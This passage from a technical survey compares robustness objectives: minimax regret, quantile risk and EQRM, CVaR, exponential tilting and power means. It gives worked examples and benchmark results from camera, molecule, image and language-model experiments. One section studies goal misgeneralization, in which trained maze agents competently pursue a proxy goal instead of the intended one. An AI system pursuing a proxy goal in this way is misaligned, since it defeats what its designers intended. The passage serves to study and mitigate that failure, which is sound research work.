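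These results don't settle whether excess loss is the right target for language models. The benchmarks measure average accuracy on tasks, while DoReMi is designed to reduce the largest excess loss over domains. The new method changes both the target and the way of searching, so the comparison can't separate their effects. The robot experiment isolates the effect of subtracting a reference loss, which was large in that setting.

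### Regret and proxy goals

In reinforcement learning, a program learns a *policy*, a rule for choosing actions, by trial and error. Researchers call each situation the policy faces a *level*, which corresponds to an environment here. A policy's *return* on a level is the total reward it collects there, with later rewards usually counting for less. Its regret is the highest return any policy could get on that level minus its own.

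*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies a failure in which a policy stays competent in new levels but pursues the wrong goal. Its main example is a simulated mouse that earns a reward for reaching cheese in a maze. In almost all training mazes the cheese is in the top left corner, so a mouse that always runs to the corner does nearly as well as one that looks for the cheese. The corner is then a *proxy goal*, and the two mice behave differently only in the rare *distinguishing levels*, where the cheese is somewhere else.

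The first theorem concerns average return, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose that a fraction α of the training levels are distinguishing, and that training finds some policy within ε of the highest average return. If α ≤ ε, that policy may pursue the proxy goal everywhere, because doing so loses nothing in the ordinary levels and at most 1 in each distinguishing level, so the average loss is at most α. But if a fraction β of the levels the mouse meets later are distinguishing, and pursuing the proxy there can lose more than C, the policy's average loss can exceed βC. With α = ε = 0.01, β = 1 and C = 0.5, a policy within 0.01 of the highest average return in training can lose more than half of the maximum return in use.

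The second theorem rules this out for any policy whose largest regret is within ε of the lowest possible. The policy sees the whole maze, so it can in principle act optimally in every level, which makes the lowest possible largest regret zero. Such a policy therefore has regret of at most ε in every level, and also on average over any collection of levels. In the numerical example, its loss in use would be at most 0.01.

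This is the "aligned" case: one policy is best in every level, so the same predictor is ideal under all the standards. A policy with exactly the highest average return would go for the cheese in every level that occurs in training. The standards lead to different policies only because real training is approximate. A policy with a nearly optimal average return can have all of its remaining error in a few rare levels, while a limit on the largest regret applies to every level. The first theorem shows that the wrong policy is possible, but it doesn't show that training will produce it.

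Optimising worst-case raw return wouldn't be a safe substitute for minimax regret. If the cheese is walled off in some maze, every policy has a return of zero there. That maze is then a worst case for every policy, so good and bad policies score the same. Every policy also has zero regret in that maze, so the maze has no effect under minimax regret.

### How rare can the revealing levels be?

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in three simple grid worlds. In the first, the cheese is usually in the corner. In the second, the cheese is usually on a dish, and the dish is the proxy goal. In the third, the mouse collects keys to open chests. Chests usually outnumber keys, so a mouse can learn to value keys for their own sake and keep collecting them when it has more than it needs. The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for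 comparison, then tested the policies only on distinguishing levels.

The experiments compared ordinary training on randomly drawn levels, which aims for a high average return, with two methods that look for levels where the current policy has high regret. One keeps a store of high-regret levels and trains on them repeatedly. The other, ACCEL, also makes small random changes to its training levels to produce similar ones. Each of these two methods had two versions. The first estimated regret as the highest return ever seen in a level minus the policy's latest average return there. The second replaced the highest return seen with the true maximum, which an algorithm computed.

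Agents given ordinary training pursued the proxy goal until distinguishing levels made up about 10% of the training levels in the corner and keys worlds, and about 1% in the dish world. In the corner world, all the regret-based methods led agents to learn the right goal at a 1% share, and some did so at lower shares. ACCEL with the true maximum return was robust in all three worlds at every share above zero, down to one level in 100,000. The least robust regret-based method was the one that only stored levels and estimated the maximum return from experience.

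The keys world shows how bad regret estimates can harm training. In its distinguishing levels, chests are rare, so a policy that is still learning seldom achieves a high return by luck. Suppose a return of 0.8 is possible, but the best so far is 0.3 and the policy now averages 0.3. The estimated regret is zero, although the true regret is 0.5, so the search passes over the level that the policy needs. In this world, ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than ordinary training.

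The method also has to be able to find distinguishing levels. In the main experiments, ACCEL's changes never turned an ordinary level into a distinguishing one, so it had none to find when the share of distinguishing levels was zero. When the changes could move the cheese away from the corner, ACCEL could learn the right goal even from a share of zero. All of this assumes that the reward is correct in the rare levels, which is a strong assumption when a developer hasn't thought of those levels in advance.

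### When the largest regret can't fall any further

The smallest achievable worst-case regret isn't always zero. Suppose a reward worth 1 is behind one of two doors, and the policy can open only one and can't see which is right. The best policy picks a door at random and has an expected regret of 0.5, since somebody who knew the level would open the right door. Regret leaves out the difficulty that remains when the level is known, but it still includes the loss from not knowing the level.

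Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, point out that this can stop learning. Suppose the policy must also solve some mazes, where its regret is 0.4 but could be zero. The largest regret is still the 0.5 from the doors, whether or not the policy improves in the mazes. A search for the highest regret therefore keeps returning to the doors, where the policy can learn nothing more, and it never practices in the mazes. Predictor D in the first section showed the same defect in raw risk.

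They propose a stricter standard that chooses among the policies that minimise the largest regret and also requires sensible behaviour in the remaining levels. They prove that their algorithm, ReMiDi, meets this standard if it converges. In their experiments, training on the highest-regret levels stopped improving the policy too early, while ReMiDi kept learning.

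## Doing well in most environments: quantile risk

A developer may be willing to accept bad results in a few environments if the predictor does well in the rest. Dwork and colleagues express this by fixing an acceptable error and limiting the share of environments that may exceed it. Eastwood and colleagues fix the share instead and make the error as low as possible. Their objective is

min over f and t of t, subject to Pr_{e∼Q}(Rₑ(f) ≤ t) ≥ α,

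where Q is the meta-distribution and the developer chooses α. The smallest t that satisfies the constraint for a given f is its *quantile risk* at level α. If a diagnostic model has a quantile risk of 0.25 at level 0.9, a new hospital from Q has at least a 90% chance of seeing an error rate of 25% or less. Financial firms apply the same measure to losses on investments and call it value at risk.

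A developer can use this objective without describing Q. Hospitals differ in more ways than a developer could list, but a fixed predictor has a single risk at each one. The quantile depends only on the distribution of those risks, and the training hospitals provide a sample of them.

### Between the median and the maximum

At α = 1 the objective is the worst-case standard, except that it ignores environments that have zero probability under Q. At α = 0.5 it minimises the median risk. Eastwood and colleagues show that this is the average-case standard if every allowed predictor's mean risk equals its median risk. This condition is demanding because a few hard environments raise the mean without changing the median. In their experiment with wildlife cameras, described below, the ERM model had a mean risk of 1.31 and a median of 0.76.

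Suppose the five environments in the first section's table are the only ones and are equally likely. Predictor A then has the lowest quantile risk, 0.10, at every level up to 0.8. Above 0.8 the quantile is the maximum, so A's quantile risk rises to 0.90 and B becomes best. C isn't best at any level. A developer who is unsure whether to set α to 0.80 or 0.81 therefore can't tell if A is the best or the worst of the three.

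### How EQRM works

The algorithm, *empirical quantile risk minimisation* (EQRM), repeats four steps:

1. Compute the model's average loss Lᵢ in each of the m training environments.
2. Estimate the distribution of risks from these m numbers.
3. Find q, the α-quantile of the estimated distribution.
4. Take a gradient step that lowers q: θ ← θ − η∇q.

Step 2 normally uses *kernel density estimation*, which puts a bell curve around each of the m risks and averages the curves. The estimated probability of a risk of at most t is

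F̂(t) = (1/m) Σ Φ((t − Lᵢ)/h),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The *bandwidth* h is the width of the curves. By default it is (4/(3m))^(1/5) times the standard deviation of the m risks. No formula gives the quantile directly, so the program finds it by repeatedly halving an interval that contains it.

Without smoothing, the estimate would assign zero probability to any risk above the largest one in training, even though a future hospital could be harder than any known one. The bell curves extend past the largest training risk, so the estimated quantile can exceed it. The next table applies the default formula to predictors A, B and C, treating the five environments as a training sample.

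| Predictor | Unsmoothed, α = 0.8 | Smoothed, α = 0.5 | Smoothed, α = 0.65 | Smoothed, α = 0.8 | Smoothed, α = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.60 | 1.35 |
| B | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.66 |

At α = 0.8 the unsmoothed quantile favours A and the smoothed one favours B. A's risk of 0.90 in the fifth environment increases the standard deviation, which widens the curves around all five risks. At α = 0.65 the smoothed quantile favours C, which no unsmoothed quantile would select. These choices may be reasonable, because five environments are too few to determine A's true 0.8-quantile, and one failure in five is a reason to worry about a sixth environment. But the value of 1.35 is wrong if the risks are error rates, which can't exceed 1. Smoothing can produce such a value because bell curves have no upper limit.

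Smoothing also determines which environments the model learns from. The gradient of q is a weighted average of the gradients in the individual environments. For C at α = 0.8, the fifth environment gets a weight of about 58%, the fourth 36% and each of the others 2%. So with few environments, training at level 0.8 gives the worst environment the most weight instead of leaving out the worst fifth.

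At high quantile levels, EQRM can give an easy environment negative weight, so that doing worse there improves its objective. Predictor D from the first section, with risks (0.20, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20, 0.35), dominates B, whose risk is 0.35 everywhere. But because D's risks vary, its smoothed 0.99-quantile is 0.43, while B's is 0.35. For any α above about 0.90, EQRM would choose B. A dominated predictor never has a strictly lower true quantile risk than the predictor that dominates it, so this choice results from the smoothed estimate, not from the quantile standard.

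Eastwood and colleagues want that behaviour in the limit. They prove that if some allowed predictor has the same risk in every training environment, then as α approaches 1, EQRM with the default bandwidth converges to equal risks, at the lowest level such a predictor can achieve. (Under further assumptions this identifies the causes of the outcome, as the section on features discusses.) Making risks equal is a different goal from minimizing the maximum risk. The objective at α = 1 is the worst-case standard, but near α = 1 the algorithm mostly penalizes differences in risk between environments.

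### The bandwidth is a guess about the tail

The bandwidth h affects how far the estimate extends beyond the known risks, and the data provide little basis for choosing it. An alternative, Silverman's rule, replaces the standard deviation with the interquartile range (the spread of the middle half of the values) divided by 1.34 whenever that is smaller. For predictor A, the interquartile range is zero because four of the five risks are identical, so the bandwidth is also zero and the estimated 0.8-quantile is 0.10 instead of 0.60. Silverman's rule therefore treats the fifth environment as an isolated exception, whereas the default rule treats it as evidence of a long tail of bad environments.

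Eastwood and colleagues found that Silverman's rule worked very well on small samples and the default worked well, while a third rule, the median distance between pairs of risks, worked poorly. Of the three, only the default guarantees that a bandwidth of zero means equal risks, a property that their result for α near 1 requires. They used the default in the experiments on cameras and molecules below.

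### How many environments the guarantee needs

The theorem behind EQRM concerns all allowed predictors at once. Write F_f⁻¹(α) for the true α-quantile of f's risk and F̂_f⁻¹(α) for the estimate. With high probability, every f satisfies

|F_f⁻¹(α − ε₂) − F̂_f⁻¹(α)| ≤ ε₁.

The error ε₁ shrinks as each environment supplies more records, and ε₂ shrinks as the number of environments grows. If ε₂ is 0.05, a calculated 0.95-quantile is a safe estimate only of the true 0.90-quantile. With too few hospitals, the guarantee of good performance therefore covers a smaller share of hospitals, and more records from the same hospitals don't increase that share. The theorem holds however the environments differ, as long as they are independent draws from Q.

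With bounded losses and unlimited records, ε₂ falls at the rate (log m/m)^(β/(2β+1)), where β measures how smooth the true distribution of risks is. For β = 1 the exponent is one third, so halving ε₂ takes somewhat more than eight times as many environments, compared with four times as many for the corresponding error of an average. A smoother distribution brings the exponent closer to one half. The smoothing in step 2 also helps the proof by limiting how many different risk distributions the estimate can produce, but it adds some bias.

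The constants in the proof are large. One term in the probability of failure is at least 8·exp(−mε²/64), where m is the number of environments and ε is the part of ε₂ due to sampling. Getting that term below 5% with ε = 0.05 takes about 130,000 environments, and with 243 the bound is uninformative. Such bounds are usually far too pessimistic, and checking one finished predictor takes many fewer environments, as the section on benchmarks explains. But the theorem can't justify reading α as a probability in any of the experiments on real data. Eastwood and colleagues say that with few environments α still controls how cautious the predictor is, but has a less precise meaning.

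A simulation with a known true distribution of environments tested the idea. With 1,000 environments and 200,000 records in each, the predictor trained at each quantile level had the lowest risk at that quantile. With fewer environments, the estimated quantiles were less accurate.

### Wildlife cameras

The main test on real data used iWildCam, in which a model identifies the animal in a camera-trap photograph. Each camera is an environment, and there are 182 classes, including one for photographs with no animal. The models were trained on 243 cameras and tested on 48 new ones. The table shows the distribution of their risks over the new cameras. The risks are losses, not error rates, so they can exceed 1.

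| Training | Mean | Median | 0.75-quantile | 0.9-quantile | 0.99-quantile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 1.31 | 0.76 | 2.25 | 2.73 | 4.99 | 5.25 |
| Group DRO | 1.73 | 1.65 | 2.18 | 3.36 | 5.29 | 5.54 |
| EQRM, α = 0.25 | 2.03 | 2.70 | 3.01 | 3.48 | 5.03 | 5.26 |
| EQRM, α = 0.5 | 1.11 | 0.68 | 1.71 | 2.15 | 4.04 | 4.11 |
| EQRM, α = 0.75 | 1.05 | 0.68 | 1.50 | 2.35 | 4.88 | 5.45 |
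| EQRM, α = 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.63 | 1.26 | 1.81 | 4.11 | 4.48 |
| EQRM, α = 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.64 | 1.30 | 2.00 | 3.44 | 3.55 |

At α = 0.9, EQRM lowered the 0.9-quantile by a third compared with ERM. Group DRO, which trains for the worst camera, had a higher maximum on new cameras than ERM. The EQRM models trained at 0.9 and 0.99 did best at their own quantiles, which fits Eastwood and colleagues' claim that each level tends to do so. But the model trained at 0.9 also had the lowest median and the lowest 0.75-quantile, and the model trained at 0.25 was worse than ERM even at the 0.25-quantile (0.46 against 0.42).

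The training procedure may explain why the match is loose. Each batch held 32 images from eight cameras, or about four images per camera. The algorithm therefore estimated a 0.9- or 0.99-quantile from eight noisy averages, and at those levels the estimate depends heavily on the bell curves. In practice, α set how strongly training emphasised the hard cameras in a batch.

EQRM had a lower mean than ERM at every level from 0.5 up, which is surprising because ERM is supposed to minimise the mean. Eastwood and colleagues suggest two reasons. The sample of only 48 test cameras may be unrepresentative. The test cameras may also come from a different distribution than the training cameras, because test environments in this collection of benchmarks tend to be harder. The second reason is doubtful here, because Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2021), who prepared the benchmark for *WILDS*, assigned cameras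 to training and testing at random and expected the two sets to be equally difficult.

There are other possible reasons. Each camera in the dataset supplied between 1 and 8,494 images, with a median of 194. Pooled ERM gives most of the weight to the cameras with the most images, whereas EQRM starts from each camera's average loss, which is closer to what a mean over cameras measures. The EQRM runs also started from a finished ERM model, so they had more training in total. A low average loss on training cameras also does not guarantee a low loss on new ones. Comparing EQRM with a version of ERM that weights cameras equally and trains for as long would separate some of these explanations.

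EQRM's gains on the usual measures were small. At α = 0.9, it classified 73.3% of images from new cameras correctly, compared with 71.5% for ERM. When Koh and colleagues trained ERM three times on the same split, its accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.5 points. Eastwood and colleagues don't report this variation for their camera results, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement in the quantiles would remain if the experiment were repeated.

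### Molecules

In the second dataset, OGB-MolPCBA, the task is to predict 128 kinds of biological activity of small molecules, such as whether a molecule binds to a certain enzyme. Each environment is a *scaffold*, a group of molecules with the same core structure. There are 44,930 scaffolds for training and 43,793 for testing.

| Training | Mean | Median | 0.9-quantile | 0.99-quantile | Maximum |
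|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.051 | 0.017 | 0.13 | 0.49 | 16.04 |
| EQRM, α = 0.9 | 0.052 | 0.015 | 0.12 | 0.47 | 10.81 |
| EQRM, α = 0.99 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.11 | 0.46 | 7.16 |

This time ERM had the lowest mean, by a small margin. EQRM was slightly better at the upper quantiles, and at α = 0.99 it cut the maximum from 16.04 to 7.16. The drop in the maximum, which Eastwood and colleagues emphasise, deserves little weight because each maximum is the loss on a single molecule out of 43,793. Koh and colleagues put the largest scaffolds in the training set and the smallest in the test set, so every test scaffold contains only one molecule. At the 0.99-quantile, which still leaves out more than 400 molecules, the improvement was only about 6%.

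The split also violates the assumption needed to interpret α. Training scaffolds contain 7.8 molecules on average, and averaging over several molecules evens out their losses. A quantile of those averages will tend to be too low for environments with only one molecule, even if the molecules are no harder to predict.

On five image benchmarks, Eastwood and colleagues compared average accuracy instead, because each benchmark had only four or six environments, too few for a meaningful tail. EQRM reached 64.1%, ERM 63.3% and CORAL, the best method in the comparison, 64.6%. In those tests they tuned α, sampling values at random between 0.5 and 0.99, rather than setting it to a share of environments they had decided to protect.

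*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) presents EQRM again, with results on the same datasets. Robey co-developed the method, so this is not an independent replication.

### Who is in the remaining share?

Quantile risk is easier to explain to a buyer than a mean or a regret, because it can be stated as "at most 25% errors at nine hospitals in ten." But if a developer quotes only the 90% and omits the 25% limit, the buyer can't judge whether the error rate is acceptable.

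It also holds only for hospitals that resemble a random draw from the same Q. Eastwood and colleagues admit that this is rare, since hospitals aren't independent when they share funders and suppliers. They propose choosing 100 US hospitals at random, collecting and labelling their data, training at the desired α and then deploying the model at all US hospitals. Random selection would address the shared funders and suppliers by making the sample representative of the hospitals that exist at the time. It wouldn't cover new hospitals or changes in the old ones, and few developers could get data from hospitals chosen at random.

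Even when the assumption holds, the true quantile doesn't limit the risk in the excluded environments. Predictor A has a 0.8-quantile of 0.10 whether its risk in the fifth environment is 0.90 or 0.11. With α = 0.9 and 300 hospitals, 30 hospitals could have a model that is nearly always wrong. These are unlikely to be a random 30. If they are the small rural hospitals, the failures all fall on the same patients, and the standard doesn't measure this. As the table for A, B and C showed, smoothing gives these environments some weight again, but the amount depends on the bandwidth rule and not on any decision about how much those patients matter.

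Ignoring part of the profile also makes the objective harder to optimise. Suppose there are ten equally likely environments. One predictor has a risk of 1 in the first environment and 0 elsewhere, and another has a risk of 1 in the second and 0 elsewhere. Both have a 0.9-quantile of 0. Tossing a coin to choose between them gives a risk of 0.5 in each of the first two environments, so the 0.9-quantile rises to 0.5. A mixture of two predictors with a quantile risk of 0 can therefore be worse than both, which never happens with the mean or the maximum. Averaging the parameters of two models can have the same effect, even if the loss is convex. The convergence guarantee for group DRO relied on convexity, and quantile risk has no equivalent guarantee. CVaR averages the risks beyond the quantile instead of discarding them, which preserves convexity and reflects how high those risks are.

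## CVaR, exponential tilting and other reweightings between average and worst case

The average-case standard fixes every environment's weight in advance, while the worst-case standard lets an adversary move all the weight to one environment. Several standards fall between the two because they let the adversary change the weights but limit how far. Let wₑ be the original weights and uₑ the adversary's, both non-negative and adding up to 1. A predictor's score is then

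ρ(f) = max_u [Σ uₑRₑ(f) − cost(u)].

If every change of weights is free, ρ is the largest risk. If every change has an infinite cost, ρ is the average.

### CVaR: a cap on each weight

*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) at level λ is the mean risk over the worst 1−λ fraction of environments. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues, 2026) also expresses it as a worst case: the highest mean risk under any reweighting of the environments that raises no weight above 1/(1−λ) times its original value.

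The two definitions agree because the adversary does best by giving the worst environment as much weight as the cap allows, then the next worst, until the weights add up to 1. With five equally weighted environments and λ = 0.4, the cap is 0.2/0.6, or one third. The worst three environments then share all the weight equally, and the score is their plain average. The three predictors in the first section score 0.367 for A, 0.350 for B and 0.333 for C. C scores best, although it came second under both the average and the maximum.

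At λ = 0 the cap keeps every environment at its original weight, so CVaR is the average. CVaR equals the maximum once the cap is loose enough to put all the weight on the worst environment, which happens at λ = 0.8 with five equally weighted environments.

CVaR is never below the quantile risk at the same level. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) cites a theorem that CVaR is the tightest convex upper bound on the quantile. The gap can still be large. Predictor A, for example, has a 0.8-quantile of 0.10 and a CVaR of 0.90 at the same level.

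Rockafellar and Uryasev published a formula in 2000 that makes CVaR easy to minimise:

CVaR_λ(f) = min_c [c + (1/(1−λ)) Σ wₑ max(Rₑ(f) − c, 0)].

Raising the threshold c by a small amount adds that amount to the first term and lowers the second by that amount times s/(1−λ), where s is the share of environments with risks above c. These effects balance when s = 1−λ, so the best c is the λ-quantile. For predictor C at λ = 0.4, c = 0.2 gives 0.2 + (0.1 + 0.3)/3 = 0.333, as before.

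A developer can therefore minimise over c and the model's parameters together with ordinary gradient steps. If every environment's risk is convex in the parameters, the whole expression is too.

### Exponential tilting: a price on distance

*Exponential tilting* lets the adversary choose any weights but charges for the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new weights and the old:

cost(u) = (1/t) Σ uₑ log(uₑ/wₑ), with t > 0.

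Maximising the score under the constraint that the weights add up to 1 gives

uₑ = wₑ exp(tRₑ)/Z, where Z = Σ wₑ exp(tRₑ).

It follows that log(uₑ/wₑ) = tRₑ − log Z. When we put this back into the score, the risks cancel and leave

ρ(f) = (1/t) log Σ wₑ exp(tRₑ(f)).

In finance this is called the *entropic risk measure*. *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization* (Li, Beirami and colleagues, 2020) proposed it as a general training objective for machine learning, and *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning* (Li, Beirami and colleagues, 2021) gives the form with an adversary.

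For predictor A at t = 5, the adversary raises the fifth environment's weight from 0.2 to 0.93. The mean risk under the new weights is 0.845, and subtracting the penalty of 0.253 for changing the weights gives a tilted risk of 0.592. The adversary changes the weights much less for C, with a divergence of 0.22 compared with 1.27 for A, and doesn't change them for B because B's risks are equal. Penalizing divergence therefore differs from restricting the weights to a ball of fixed radius, which would allow the same divergence for every predictor.

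As t approaches 0, the tilted risk approaches the average risk. For small t, it is roughly the average plus t/2 times the variance of the risks, which resembles penalties such as V-REx (covered in the section on features). As t grows, the tilted risk approaches the maximum risk, and with N equally weighted environments the gap between them is at most (log N)/t.

Group DRO uses the same exponential factor but applies it to the previous weights instead of the original ones. If the risks stayed constant and every round updated all the environments, s rounds with step size η would give the same weights as tilting with t = sη. Group DRO therefore keeps shifting weight to the worst environment, whereas tilting with a fixed t leaves some weight on the others.

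### Power means: a limit on uneven weights

A third family raises the risks to a power q before averaging them and then takes the root:

ρ(f) = (Σ wₑRₑ(f)^q)^(1/q).

The *power mean*, or L_q norm, of a non-negative risk profile equals the average at q = 1 and approaches the maximum as q grows. With N equally weighted environments, it is at least N^(−1/q) times the maximum.

The power mean is also a worst case over weights, except that the new weights need not add up to 1. The adversary multiplies each environment's weight wₑ by a factor rₑ, so the new weight is uₑ = wₑrₑ. By Hölder's inequality, the power mean is the largest value of Σ wₑrₑRₑ subject to Σ wₑrₑ^p ≤ 1, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. The new weights usually add up to less than 1. For A at q = 2, their total is 0.63.

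*Information-Theoretic Generalization for Set-Input Optimization-Valued Objectives* (Futami and Fujisawa, 2026) describes a related family, named after Cressie and Read. This family also limits a power of the factors but keeps the total at 1. When the power is 2 and the limit is not too loose, the score is the mean risk plus a fixed multiple of the standard deviation.

The table gives all three families' scores for the first section's predictors.

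| Standard | A | B | C | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR, λ = 0.1 | 0.278 | 0.350 | 0.289 | A |
| CVaR, λ = 0.4 | 0.367 | 0.350 | 0.333 | C |
| CVaR, λ = 0.7 | 0.633 | 0.350 | 0.433 | B |
| Tilting, t = 0.1 | 0.265 | 0.350 | 0.281 | A |
| Tilting, t = 5 | 0.592 | 0.350 | 0.320 | C |
| Tilting, t = 20 | 0.820 | 0.350 | 0.421 | B |
| Power mean, q = 1.1 | 0.275 | 0.350 | 0.282 | A |
| Power mean, q = 2 | 0.412 | 0.350 | 0.303 | C |
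| Power mean, q = 10 | 0.766 | 0.350 | 0.426 | B |

C is best for λ between 0.20 and 0.47, for t between about 0.4 and 8.3, and for q between about 1.2 and 4. It is never best under the true quantile, as the previous section showed.

### Which of these are coherent?

In 1999 Philippe Artzner and colleagues proposed four axioms for measures of financial risk. For risk profiles they are:

1. *Monotonicity:* if f's risk is no higher than g's in any environment, f's score is no higher than g's.
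2. *Translation:* adding a constant to the risk in every environment adds that constant to the score.
3. *Homogeneity:* multiplying every risk by a positive number multiplies the score by that number.
4. *Subadditivity:* the score of the sum of two profiles is at most the sum of their scores.

A measure that satisfies all four is *coherent*.

| Standard | Monotonicity | Translation | Homogeneity | Subadditivity |
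|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, maximum, CVaR | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Tilted risk | yes | yes | no | no |
| Power mean, q > 1 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Quantile | yes | yes | yes | no |

Tilted risk is not homogeneous because t has units. Switching from fractions to percentages multiplies every risk by 100, so t = 5 then behaves as t = 500 did before. Keeping the same ranking requires dividing t by 100, whereas CVaR's λ can stay the same.

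Power means fail translation because the adversary's weights don't add up to 1. At q = 2, C beats A, but if we add 2 to every loss, A narrowly beats C. This can happen by accident when a model forecasts a continuous quantity under log loss, because changing the quantity's unit of measurement adds a constant to every loss and so can change which model is best.

The quantile is not subadditive. In the earlier example with ten environments, two predictors each have a 0.9-quantile of 0, but the sum of their profiles has a 0.9-quantile of 1. Any score that is subadditive and homogeneous is convex, meaning that a mixture of two profiles never scores above the same mixture of their scores. Tilted risk is also convex, although it is neither subadditive nor homogeneous.

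CVaR is coherent, but it ignores differences among environments outside the worst 1−λ fraction. It can therefore score two predictors equally even when one dominates the other, as the maximum did with D and B. Tilted risk and power means with a finite parameter increase with every environment's risk, so they always rank D ahead of B.

### Reweighting environments or single examples

All these formulas also work when each "environment" is a single training record, which is convenient when the records have no environment labels. But the adversary can then put more weight on the individual records the predictor gets wrong, as it could in a divergence ball.

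The same reversal occurs with the earlier classifiers H, whose errors are concentrated in a small group, and J, whose errors are spread evenly. At λ = 0.5, J has the lower CVaR over groups (0.12 against 0.15), but H has the lower CVaR over patients (0.20 against 0.24).

Reweighting individual examples can also distort probability forecasts. Löhr and colleagues prove that the part of the loss above the CVaR threshold is generally not proper, even if the original loss was. In their example, the true probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, the loss is log loss and the threshold is 0.5. The forecast that minimizes the expected loss above the threshold is then about 0.61 and 0.39, because reducing the likely outcome's loss below 0.5 brings no benefit.

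CVaR over environments causes less distortion, because the loss inside each environment is still an ordinary average. If the predictor is unrestricted, the best forecast is calibrated for the hardest mixture that the cap allows. For the two clinics, the average-case forecast was 0.45 and the worst-case forecast was 0.5. At λ = 0.1, clinic 2 can have a weight of up to 0.556, and the best forecast is 0.478. For λ ≥ 1/6, the cap allows the least favourable weights, so the best forecast stays at 0.5.

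Li and colleagues tilt at both levels, using one parameter t for the losses within each group and another for the resulting group scores. The two parameters can have opposite signs, so that a negative t within groups protects against wrong labels by lowering the weight of records with high losses, while a positive t across groups still helps a neglected group.

They tested this on a small HIV-1 dataset with one rare record for every 20 common ones, after shuffling the labels of 30% of the records. ERM classified 24.0% of the rare class correctly. Tilting with t = 50 across classes and t = −2 across records raised accuracy on the rare class to 77.8% and overall accuracy from 83.1% to 90.0%. The best competing method reached 56.5% on the rare class. A single positive tilt over records would have given the mislabelled ones more weight.

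Li and colleagues also applied group-level tilting to principal component analysis of credit data from people with more and less education. Setting t = 200 made the two groups' losses almost identical, as under the worst-case standard, while t = 10 narrowed the gap less.

### Early tests on perturbed images

Much of the early experimental work concerned small changes to images. The slightly altered versions of each image are its set of environments. The classifier gets a score for each image based on these versions, and the standard is the average of those scores over all images. Training on random alterations corresponds to the average case within each image's set, while *adversarial training* corresponds to the worst case because it looks for the alteration that harms the classifier most.

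Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, proposed power means as a scale between the average and the worst case. The power mean is difficult to estimate when its exponent q is large, because it depends mostly on a few rare alterations with high losses, which random sampling often misses. Their method gradually shifts the sampling towards these alterations by drawing each with probability proportional to its loss raised to a power that increases from 0 to q. It then takes the geometric mean of the sampled losses. This gave much better estimates than random sampling, but using it in training took a lot of computation because each estimate needs many steps.

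Robey and colleagues trained with CVaR instead. For each image they drew random alterations, adjusted the threshold c over several steps, then updated the model on the losses above c. The table shows some of their results on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. The second-to-last column gives the percentage of images that a classifier got right under at least 99% of random alterations, and the last column gives the percentage it got right under a deliberate attack.

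| Training | Unaltered images | 99% of alterations | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 94.38 | 79.17 | 1.25 |
| Tilting | 93.19 | 76.46 | 8.93 |
| Power mean | 85.07 | 74.76 | 3.24 |
| Adversarial training (PGD) | 84.38 | 82.32 | 47.07 |
| CVaR | 93.82 | 88.55 | 0.71 |

CVaR did best at resisting 99% of alterations and lost almost no accuracy on unaltered images, but it was the least accurate under attack. The alterations that fool the network are so rare that they count for little even at the maximum weight CVaR allows. Likewise, at λ = 0.99, an environment with an original weight of 0.0001 can't get a weight above 0.01, however badly the predictor does there, so an intermediate standard doesn't protect against severe failure in a rare environment.

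The paper also analyzes a simple model of two Gaussian classes in d dimensions. Guarding against any fixed share of alterations below 100% raises the best achievable error by an amount that shrinks like 1/√d, while the increase from guarding against all of them doesn't shrink. These image classifiers are old, but the theoretical contrast doesn't depend on them.

### Language models

Preference learning trains a language model on judgements about which of two responses is better. Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, treat it as a game in which the model's responses compete with an opponent's. The usual objective is the average win rate. They replace the average over the opponent's responses with CVaR or a tilted average, so that a model gains less from beating most responses easily if it loses badly to the rest.

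They trained on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of response pairs labelled for helpfulness and harm, and counted a response as a win only if it was both preferred and safer. The next table shows the mean win rate, in per cent, on the worst eighth of the prompts.

| Training objective | Random prompts | Helpfulness conflicts with safety | Severe harm | Mild harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 27.1 | 33.8 | 57.2 | 50.8 |
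| Tilting, parameter 5 | 30.8 | 37.1 | 54.8 | 48.8 |
| Tilting, parameter 10 | 37.1 | 40.3 | 60.9 | 53.6 |
| CVaR, worst quarter | 36.8 | 37.2 | 56.5 | 49.4 |
| CVaR, worst eighth | 30.8 | 34.2 | 56.8 | 48.6 |

The stronger tilt improved all four columns, and the researchers found no significant loss in the average rate at which judges preferred its responses. The evidence for the other versions is weaker. Both CVaR models did slightly worse than the average-case model on the prompts about harm, and the margins of error for random prompts were around ten points. Training for the worst eighth also did no better on the worst eighth of prompts than training for the worst quarter. This is less surprising given that the training objective concerned the opponent's responses rather than the prompts, and reweighting one source of variation needn't protect against another.

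In *Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) reweighted environments. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model to imitate three specialist models, one each for mathematics, code and instruction following, and adjusted each domain's share of the training as they went.

Group DRO worked badly here because the estimated losses were noisy. The domain with the highest estimated loss changed 52 times in 145 steps, and in more than half of the steps without a spike, the gap between the two highest estimated losses was smaller than the noise. A brief spike in the code loss raised that domain's weight from 0.30 to 0.56, and the weight stayed high after the spike had passed. Unlike tilting, group DRO starts each update from the previous weights, so a single bad reading affects all later weights.

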